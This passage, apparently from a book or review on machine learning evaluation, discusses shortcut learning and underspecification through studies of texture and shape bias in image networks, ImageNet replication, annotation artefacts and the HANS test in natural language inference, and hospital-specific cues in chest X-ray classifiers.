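Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this reading in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The texture in a cue-conflict image also carried colour and pieces of outline, so a network that labelled an image "chair" may have recognised parts of a chair. Style transfer also covered the background with the texture, so the texture category took up more of the picture. People gave their answers by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. Finally, a forced choice shows which cue a model follows when the two conflict, but not how much it depends on either in an ordinary photograph.

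Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the squares. A three-by-three grid breaks up the overall outline, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up the object's parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting images to grey. Twenty people and 12 networks sorted images from a set of 800 into the same 16 categories as before, but this time people chose from written names. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered ones.

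| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT (a transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

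ResNet-50 with basic training kept most of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture, but only slightly more than a quarter of it when shuffling disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

The shuffling result is hard to explain if the network only adds up textures, since each square keeps its own texture. The squares in a six-by-six grid are about 37 pixels wide, which is wider than the windows a BagNet used to score 86.4% on ImageNet. ResNet-50 must therefore have used something that extends beyond the squares, unless the artificial edges between them disrupted its classifications. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations may introduce such effects.

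The comparison between texture and shape is less reliable because the two alterations were not equally strong. In a check of the methods, the smoothing filter reduced the measure of texture to 52% of its original value, while six-by-six shuffling reduced the measure of shape to 18%. A stronger filter might have lowered the networks' accuracy further. Most of the images were also ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, so the experiment is weaker evidence about difficult photographs.

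The two experiments are compatible. A network may need local shape to recognise an ordinary photograph and still label a picture "elephant" when elephant skin covers all of it. The networks of 2018 did label pictures this way, but "texture bias" may be the wrong name for the cause.

Their behaviour also depended on how they were trained. With the same architecture, a modern training procedure raised ResNet-50's remaining accuracy under local shuffling from 27.6% to 61.8%. CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, came closest to people overall. Newer designs were not always better, as EfficientNet shows, and some of the improvement may have come from training on images altered in ways similar to the test. Burgert and colleagues also cite evidence that even robust models make different errors from people, so a similar profile does not establish that CLIP recognises objects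 as people do. CLIP is an older model, and the experiment did not include the large multimodal models that now answer questions about pictures.

The training data also affected which features the model relied on. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 depended more on colour when trained on medical images and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images. Fields and housing estates differ more in surface pattern than in outline, so texture may be a good way to tell them apart.

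### Why training favours some features

An image usually contains several features that could identify its category, and networks do not learn to rely on them equally. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks favour the simplest feature.

In one experiment, they joined a handwritten digit and a small photograph into a single image. Every image in one class combined a zero with a car, and every image in the other combined a one with a truck. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart, but the digits were much easier to distinguish. To check that a network could learn from the photographs, they trained GoogLeNet on those alone, and it reached 95.4% accuracy.

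They then trained four standard networks, including GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, on 50,000 of the combined images, and all four reached 100% accuracy. To see which half of the image was responsible, Shah and colleagues replaced the digit in each test image with a random one, so that it was unrelated to the class. The networks could no longer tell the classes apart. When they restored the digits and randomised the photographs instead, the networks' predictions and confidence stayed the same. The networks did not use a feature they could learn, much as the network in the stars-and-moons example did not use shape.

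This preference can even lower the score on the benchmark's own test. Shah and colleagues made an artificial dataset in which a single threshold on one feature separated the classes with 95% accuracy. Other features were perfectly reliable but needed a more complicated boundary with six linear pieces. The networks learned these features and scored 100% when the simple feature was absent, but ignored them and scored about 95% on the test when it was present. They still classified between 98% and 99.9% of the training examples correctly, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions to the simple rule without learning a better one.

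These demonstrations use features that the experimenters built in. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that researchers turned to such partly artificial datasets because they had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Nobody can easily count the linear pieces needed to recognise elephant skin, so the claim that networks favour texture because it is simpler is only a plausible guess.

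In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how well it predicts the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated images that each contained a circle and a square. The colour of each shape gave evidence about the class, and the best possible classifier would ignore the shapes' sizes. But when both colours were equally reliable, ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied too much on the larger shape's colour. At a size ratio of four to one, it did so even when that colour was less reliable.

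They also derived this trade-off for a simplified network with one hidden layer. Let a be the strength with which a feature appears in the input, and let μ measure how far apart the feature places the two classes. The feature's predictivity is then

ρ = Φ(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In their approximation, a network with the common ReLU type of hidden unit is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

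a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂.

A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04. The less reliable feature therefore has more influence once it is about 1.24 times as strong in the input. This bias disappears in a purely linear network. The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and some experiments with trained networks used strength ratios of up to 64.

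Hermann and colleagues found similar behaviour in photographs of birds against land or water backgrounds. In the training images, the bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive too, the network's accuracy on test images where bird and background conflicted fell much more than an optimal classifier's would have. Shrinking the background or removing its colour helped. Backgrounds and textures both tend to cover many pixels, which may be why networks use them so easily.

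Outside artificial datasets, the two properties are harder to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the correct label. This measure of availability can also miss a shortcut that the network learns after another one.

### New photographs for an old test

If a model can do well on ImageNet from local evidence, years of rising scores might reflect only skill at ImageNet. Researchers had also tuned their models on the same public test images for years, so the models might have adapted to those images. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set with new images in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*

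The researchers collected new photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had used, and chose ones uploaded in a similar period. Paid online workers then looked at grids of 48 candidates and selected those that showed a given category. The grids also included original ImageNet photographs, so the researchers could see how often workers selected them. For each category, the researchers chose ten new photographs that workers had selected about as often as the originals, 10,000 in all, and removed incorrect ones by hand.

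Every model did worse on the new photographs, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the order hardly changed. The top model moved from first place to third, and AlexNet stayed in 64th. Across all the models, the relation was approximately

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

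Each extra point on the old test images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones. If later models had increasingly adapted to the old images, they should have gained less on the new images than on the old. The result is good evidence against this worst kind of over-tuning, although Recht and colleagues could not rule out a form that lowers all models' scores on the new images by about the same amount.

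They think the new photographs were slightly harder. To test how much the choice of photographs matters, they made two more versions from the same pool of candidates. In the version that caused the large drop, workers had selected the average photograph 73% of the time, and the models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original test. With an average selection rate of 85%, the drop was only 3.2 points, and at 93% the models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original. This difference of about 14 points was as large as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and a few similar ones. But selection rates do not fully explain the drop. The original photographs had an average rate of 71%, so by this measure the new ones should not have been harder.

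The rebuilt test could not settle the texture dispute, because elephant skin was still a good sign of an elephant in the new photographs.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, studied larger changes in test data. They trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on test data from the original source with its accuracy on shifted test data. They plotted these accuracies on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100% by replacing an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p).

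On this scale, the models often lay close to a straight line. For 219 ImageNet models tested on the rebuilt test set, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the new scores (an R² of 0.996). The R² was 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years and 0.990 for small photographs with artificial fog. The fit was weaker for wildlife photographs from cameras in new places, with an R² of 0.881 for networks first trained on ImageNet and only 0.536 for those trained from scratch. In several of these comparisons, Miller and colleagues also varied the models' settings, the length of training and the amount of training data, which moved models along the line but rarely away from it.

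Recht and colleagues had already described a simple way in which such a line could arise. Suppose that each model has a single level of skill, s, and each image a level of difficulty, τ. The model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test are normally distributed with mean m and variance σ², the model's accuracy is

p = Φ((s − m) / √(σ² + 1)).

On the probit scale, this becomes (s − m)/√(σ² + 1), which is a straight line in s. Two tests of different difficulty will therefore give different scores but always rank the models in the same order. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. On this account, the scores could stop following a straight line if the models also differed in a second way, such as how much they rely on a background that changes in the new test.

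### Sound rankings, unreliable scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt uses results like these to defend benchmarks. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he accepts most of the usual criticisms, including that models exploit quirks in the data. He argues that ImageNet worked anyway because rankings carry over from one dataset to another, even though scores do not. He calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". Freiesleben and Zezulka note that researchers justify new methods largely by showing that they beat the best earlier result, so it matters whether rankings carry over.

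Hardt cites ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything but size. When researchers trained the main architectures of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Those that learned best from ImageNet were evidently better at learning from images in general, whatever features they used.

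But ImageNot compares architectures after retraining, so it cannot show that a network already trained on ImageNet will work on other images. The ranking may be enough for a researcher choosing an architecture, but someone deciding whether a trained model is good enough to use needs to know how often it will be right. The ranking also does not match every property of interest. ResNet-50 scores 76.1% on ImageNet and AlexNet 56.5%, but AlexNet chose shape almost twice as often in the cue-conflict experiment.

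### When the order breaks or reverses

The invented cow classifier illustrates how a ranking might reverse. The model that relied on grass scored 98% on the test and 70% in use. A model that identifies the cow itself but makes random errors on 4% of photographs would score 96% in both, ranking below the grass model on the test and far above it in use.

The relation does not hold on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for detecting tumours. The shifted test uses images from a hospital that supplied none of the training images and may stain and scan its samples differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the original test scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from the new hospital. In this case of underspecification, the original score is almost useless for choosing a model.

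Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that the relation can even reverse. They took ten networks already trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the data. As training continued, accuracy on the original test tended to rise slightly while accuracy at the new hospital fell. The pattern was clearer when they trained sets of 24 classifiers together and penalised them for relying on the same features. Some of these classifiers did worse on the original test but better at the new hospital.

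Inverse relations also appeared to some extent on four of five other datasets, including the bird photographs with land and water backgrounds. Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed these relations partly by comparing different architectures at the end of training. When they pooled their own networks and kept only those trained for ten passes, the inverse pattern disappeared from the plot. Where the relation is inverse, researchers who use the original test to decide when to stop training may discard the version of a network that would work best elsewhere.

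It is unclear how often this happens in practice. The ordinarily trained Camelyon17 models differed little in original accuracy, and researchers built the bird dataset so that backgrounds would mislead models. Teney and colleagues suggest that mild shifts tend to preserve the ranking of models, while severe shifts are more likely to reverse it. A strong correlation under one shift is therefore weak evidence that the correlation will hold under a more severe one.

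Hardt does not extend his defence to current language models. ImageNet models were usually trained on the same data, but language models are trained on large and different collections of web text. A weaker model may therefore rank higher because its training data included more material that resembles the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. Language model rankings also often combine scores from many tasks, which makes the rankings less stable. On some popular multi-task benchmarks, adding weak models can change the order of the strongest ones.

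## Natural language inference and models with equal scores but different rules

The Camelyon17 classifiers had similar scores on the original test but very different scores at a new hospital. A similar result in language processing is easier to interpret, because researchers can write sentences on which a suspected rule and the correct one give different answers. They have done this for natural language inference, a task in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral).

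For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" implies "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". It neither implies nor contradicts "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) quotes the view that solving the task perfectly would require human-level understanding of language.

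### Clues in the second sentence

SNLI and MultiNLI are two large benchmarks for this task. For SNLI, paid online workers read a photo caption and wrote three new sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. MultiNLI extended the method to fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other kinds of text.

People who write many such sentences develop habits. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for these by measuring how strongly each word w was associated with each label c,

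PMI(w, c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))],

which is zero if the word and the label are independent. Words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" indicated contradiction, and so did "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. To write an entailed sentence, workers often made the caption vaguer, turning a dog into an animal or a beach into "outdoors". For a neutral one, they often added a purpose or a detail that the caption did not mention. The example about the dogs comes from the workers' own instructions and may have encouraged some of these habits. Length was also a clue, since about half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral.

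Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artefacts. They do not make any single example wrong and only become visible across the whole dataset. To test how well the artefacts predict the labels, the researchers trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Poliak and colleagues did the same with a neural network. Without the premise, one would expect a model to do little better than always choosing the most common label.

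| Accuracy without the premise | Most common label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 35% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Poliak and colleagues also tested eight other datasets, and on four of them their network did better than always guessing the most common label. On one it scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%. Some of this success may be legitimate. One dataset includes the hypothesis "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", which a model with general knowledge could accept whatever the premise was. But a model can't use general knowledge to determine whether the person in a particular photograph is asleep, so such knowledge is a poor explanation for the SNLI result.

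Gururangan and colleagues tested whether models use the clues in the hypothesis when they also have the premise. They labeled test items easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got them right and hard if it got them wrong. The best of three ordinary models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. We would expect this gap if the model relied on the clues, but the hard items may also be harder for other reasons.

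*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) describes a more direct check, in which models received uninformative premises. A model that ignored clues in the hypothesis should then have done equally badly on easy and hard items. The language model RoBERTa scored 23.3 points higher on the easy ones, so it was using those clues.

Removing the easy items does not necessarily solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, which would create a new clue. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

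### Three rules based on shared words

A model could also judge a pair by how many words the two sentences share. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that MultiNLI encouraged this. In MultiNLI's training set, they found 2,158 entailed pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise, and only 261 such pairs with another label. In 133 of those 261, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could handle them by adding a rule about negation and otherwise still rely on overlap.

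McCoy and colleagues built a shifted test called HANS to check for this rule and two narrower versions of it. It has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, and in every pair the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The rules give the right answer for half the pairs. The templates avoid absurd hypotheses such as "The book read the student", which a model could reject without considering the premise. Each pair is labeled only by whether the premise implies the hypothesis, so guessing would score 50%.

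The table shows how BERT, one of the strongest language models of the time, performed after training on MultiNLI. The rule fails on every example pair.

| Rule: a premise implies any... | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | BERT where the rule works | BERT where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence made from its words (word overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
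| unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| complete grammatical unit within it (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI, and three older models scored between 67% and 77%. The older models scored between 1% and 11% on the HANS pairs where the rules fail.

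Scores so far below chance mean that the models consistently gave the answers that the rules predict. They do not establish which rule a model follows, because the rules overlap. A complete grammatical unit of the premise is also an unbroken run of words, and both use only words from the premise. BERT did not always give the predicted answer. It was right 39% of the time on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% of the time when the subject and object changed places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

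People also find HANS harder than MultiNLI. McCoy and colleagues excluded the many online workers who failed control questions, and the rest still scored 76%, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists scored 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether or not the rules gave the right answer, so they probably weren't following the rules.

### Adding the missing examples

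BERT's failure on swapped subjects and objects is surprising because earlier experiments had shown that it could make verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues suspected that training on MultiNLI had not led BERT to use this distinction for inference. To test this, they added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to the training set, an increase of about 8%.

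After this training, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS. One of the older models, which ignores word order, still got only 26% right on the pairs where the word-overlap rule fails. That model represents "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge" identically, however much data it is trained on. So BERT had failed largely because of its training, whereas the older model's design prevented it from learning the distinction. BERT's MultiNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so someone who looked at that benchmark alone would have missed the improvement.

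To test whether BERT had only learned the templates, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training several times, each time leaving out different templates and testing on those. BERT got 100% of the subject–object swaps right without having trained on them. It did less well with passives. When the added examples included only passives that imply the hypothesis, or only passives that do not, it scored 0% on the other kind. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, answering according to whether the premise was passive.

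They also tested comparison sentences from another dataset, such as one about a cat that is not nastier than a dog. On pairs where the premise did not imply the hypothesis, the added examples raised BERT's score from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. As with the one-shot detectors, broader training data helped with new cases but did not solve all of them.

### A hundred copies of one model

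The first HANS results came from a single BERT model trained on MultiNLI. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the same version of BERT on the same MultiNLI examples. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

| Accuracy of the 100 copies | Lowest | Average | Highest |
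|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, where the word-overlap rule fails | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| HANS, where the subsequence rule fails | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, where the constituent rule fails | 3% | 13% | 24% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |

On MultiNLI, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average, but on the subject–object swaps one copy was always wrong and another was right two thirds of the time. The better copies could partly tell entailments from non-entailments, rather than just answering "entailment" less often. All 100 copies got at least 93% of the word-overlap pairs that are entailments right, and one also got 55% of those that are not, though it was still far from having learned the correct rule.

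MultiNLI scores could hardly have shown which copies were better. The McCoy group tested the copies on 9,815 items. If pairs that contradict the word-overlap rule are as rare among those items as in the training set, a copy that followed the rule would get only six or seven of them wrong because of it. The highest and lowest MultiNLI scores differ by about 118 items.

McCoy and colleagues think that training can end in many different sets of weights that fit the data about equally well, and that small random differences determine which one it reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) supports this view. It reports that the copies that did relatively well on the word-overlap pairs and the copies that failed lie in different "basins", which are regions of low training error separated by weights that fit the data less well.

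### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) argues that this problem is widespread. Let R(f) again be a model's expected penalty on fresh data from the training source, and let F* be the set of models whose R(f) is close to the lowest possible. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. If developers judge models only by R(f), they will get an arbitrary member of this set, even when another member would work much better in use.

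Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and remain infectious for an average of D days. In a population of N people, of whom S are still susceptible, the number of infected people I changes as

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D.

Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S is close to N and the equation becomes

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I.

Early case numbers therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. A difference of 0.2 per day is consistent with β = 0.3 and D = 10, but also with β = 0.7 and D = 2. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and less than 5% in the second. More early data of the same kind would not help much to tell them apart, but knowing how long patients stay infectious would.

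D'Amour and colleagues found similar ambiguity in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random starting point. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The group reproduced the variation on HANS and found that it also depends on random choices in BERT's original training.

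Underspecification explains why the ResNet-50 copies differed on the pixelated photographs, but it does not by itself explain why they all did so badly. The average drop was 56 points, far more than the variation between copies. Similarly, all 100 BERT copies failed badly on the HANS subsequence pairs.

### How this differs from shortcut learning

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, in which a good rule would score as well as a bad one, from cases in which the bad rule scores higher. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information missing from the photograph, so a network that did not use them would have scored lower on the test. D'Amour and colleagues expect identically trained models to share the same defect in such cases,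 but to differ under underspecification.

But shared failures can also occur when the data do not favour either rule, as with the stars and moons. Networks tend to learn some features more readily than others, so many copies may learn the same bad rule. Finding no variation between copies is therefore not good evidence against underspecification, though variation is good evidence for it.

Underspecification and shortcut learning are compatible explanations, since underspecification is one reason training and testing may fail to exclude a shortcut. The word-overlap rule on MultiNLI is an example of both. The hypothesis clues in SNLI may be more like the ink marks, because "nobody" does predict contradiction on the test, and a model that is unsure about a sentence will gain points by using that clue.

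If the bad rule scores higher on the benchmark, the benchmark's makers have to change it. If a better rule wouldn't lower the score, developers can look for an additional way to select that rule. McCoy and colleagues suggest models with stronger built-in preferences or training data that cover more kinds of sentence. Developers could also train many copies and keep the one that does best on HANS. But the best of the 100 still got nearly half of the difficult word-overlap pairs wrong, and HANS would no longer be an independent test of the chosen copy.

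### Clues that need both sentences

A low score without the premise does not show that a dataset is sound, though researchers have sometimes taken it as evidence of this. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrate the problem with a version of SNLI containing a trivial clue that a model can use only if it has both sentences. Each premise contains one of the code words A, C and E, each hypothesis contains B, D or F, and the combination determines the label.

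| | Hypothesis contains B | Hypothesis contains D | Hypothesis contains F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise contains A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise contains C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Premise contains E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so a single code word gives no information about the label. A model given both sentences can look up the answer from the two code words and score 100% without understanding either sentence. The word-overlap rule is a more realistic shortcut that a hypothesis-only baseline would never detect, because measuring overlap requires the premise.

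Feng and colleagues also looked for such clues in the real SNLI. Their classifier scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. Adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised the score to 74.6%, so the classifier solved 15% of the items that had seemed to need the premise. In one of them, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera". The model correctly answered "contradiction", probably because people in captions who look at cameras are usually smiling.

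Feng and colleagues regard the extra noun as useless to a person, so they count this gain as an artefact. That seems too strict for some items. In another of their examples, the noun is "train", from "toy train", and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. The noun is some evidence that the hypothesis is true. The 15% is better read as an upper limit on what this clue contributes.

The same problem affects datasets whose makers use partial-input models to filter out easy questions. Feng and colleagues cite SWAG, a multiple-choice benchmark filtered this way. BERT, which had access to the full input, still solved it easily.

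### Language models in 2025 and 2026

*UNMASK* (2026) reproduced the original failure. BERT models with ordinary training got 9.5% of the HANS pairs right where the word-overlap rule fails, 1.4% where the subsequence rule fails and 5.3% where the constituent rule fails. The word-overlap score had a standard deviation of 9.8 points across three training runs. The best training method that preserved accuracy on entailments raised the three scores to 55.5%, 19.3% and 34.7%.

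Newer models can show the same weakness after similar training. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), models from the LLaMA and Qwen families that learned the task from a small part of MultiNLI correctly labeled 39.2% and 45.1% of the HANS pairs on which the rules fail. Also teaching them general principles for the task raised these scores only to 47.5% and 50.3%.

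Small models can also fail without such training. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3% on all of HANS with a few examples in its prompt. Half of the pairs are entailments, so a score near 50% could come from guessing or from labelling nearly every pair as entailment. Amplifying parts of the network that help process certain sentence structures raised the score to 54.9%.

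Larger models do much better on a related task. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested how well models judge whether a conclusion follows logically from two statements. Six of the models scored above 95%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.6%. Its answers matched the believability of the conclusions only 51.7% of the time, so it was not simply accepting plausible conclusions.

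This is good evidence that the best models of 2025 could follow the logical form of a short argument. It is only indirect evidence about word overlap, and none of these experiments tested the strongest models of 2026 on HANS. A high score from one of those models would also be hard to interpret, because HANS and its templates have been public since 2019 and may be in the training data.

The datasets also still contain clues. Language models now write some of the sentences that crowd workers used to write, and their writing has recurring patterns too. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) trained hypothesis-only classifiers on datasets written by three language models. These classifiers did much better on the other model-written datasets than on SNLI, which suggests that different language models leave similar clues.

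Some dataset makers now look for such clues before they publish. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tested how often one could guess the correct label, out of three, from word overlap alone. The guess was correct for 57.0% of items before filtering and 39.7% in the final hard set.

Researchers have also adapted these checks to language models that judge where an AI agent made a mistake. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) uses partial-input baselines to find clues in the records of the agents' work, then tests whether the judges rely on them. The test moves a clue elsewhere in the record but leaves the mistake in place, so if the judge's answer changes, the clue must be the reason.

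## Medical and spatial images answered from the wrong evidence

Hospitals use different scanners and image-processing software, and their technicians add different marks to chest X-rays. A network can learn to recognise where an image comes from using these differences, which have nothing to do with the patient's lungs. This helps it predict disease if patients at one hospital are ill more often than those at another.

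### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether networks do this, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a hospital network in Indiana. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Many of Mount Sinai's patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's were outpatients. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted cases where the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

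The metric in this experiment is the AUC, the probability that the network gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. All the test images were new to the networks.

| Trained on | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both combined | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
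| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their combined images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on each hospital's images separately. In the combined test, a network can gain points by ranking Mount Sinai's images above those from NIH. Suppose that a model ranks images by hospital alone and breaks ties at random. If a is the share of the pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and b is the share of the other images that do, then

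AUC = ½(1 + a − b).

At the hospitals' overall pneumonia rates, a is about 0.92 and b is about 0.20, so the AUC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 for a model of this kind, which used nothing in the X-ray.

The researchers trained a separate network only to identify which hospital an image came from. It correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping it out would not have helped much, because about 36 of the 49 regions in an average NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly separate images taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, which used scanners from another manufacturer and had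 less pneumonia.

A network may recognise which hospital an image came from without using that information to diagnose pneumonia. To test for this use, Zech and colleagues created training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between two hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and 5% of all patients had pneumonia. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score on new images from the two hospitals rose to 0.899, but the Indiana score fell to 0.641. With the imbalance reversed, the scores were 0.849 and 0.683 respectively.

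This is good evidence that the training data caused the shortcut. The ordinary test did not reveal the shortcut because the test images had the same imbalance.

The size of the harm is less certain. The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test and 0.815 in Indiana, but much of this apparent loss comes from the inflated combined score, and none of the three networks did better than 0.815 in Indiana. The Indiana results are also imprecise, since only 39 of its images showed pneumonia.

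### How COVID-19 detectors used the wrong cues

The first detectors of COVID-19 in chest X-rays could use an even stronger clue, because their developers often took all the images of infected patients from one source and all the others from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* by combining 408 X-rays of infected patients, taken from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 X-rays from NIH that showed no COVID-19.

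The networks did very well on held-out images from these sources, but lost half their performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. The researchers also trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because all the images came from one region. These networks also did well on held-out images and poorly on the other dataset. The Spanish images without COVID-19 came from a single hospital and an earlier period, while those with COVID-19 came from several hospitals.

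The drop could have had causes other than a shortcut. Large networks might be especially prone to learning irrelevant details, but simpler ones did no better. The X-rays in publications might also show unusually clear cases, whereas the Spanish cases were labelled by laboratory tests and included patients whose lungs looked normal. But DeGrave and colleagues still found the drop when they counted only the Spanish cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

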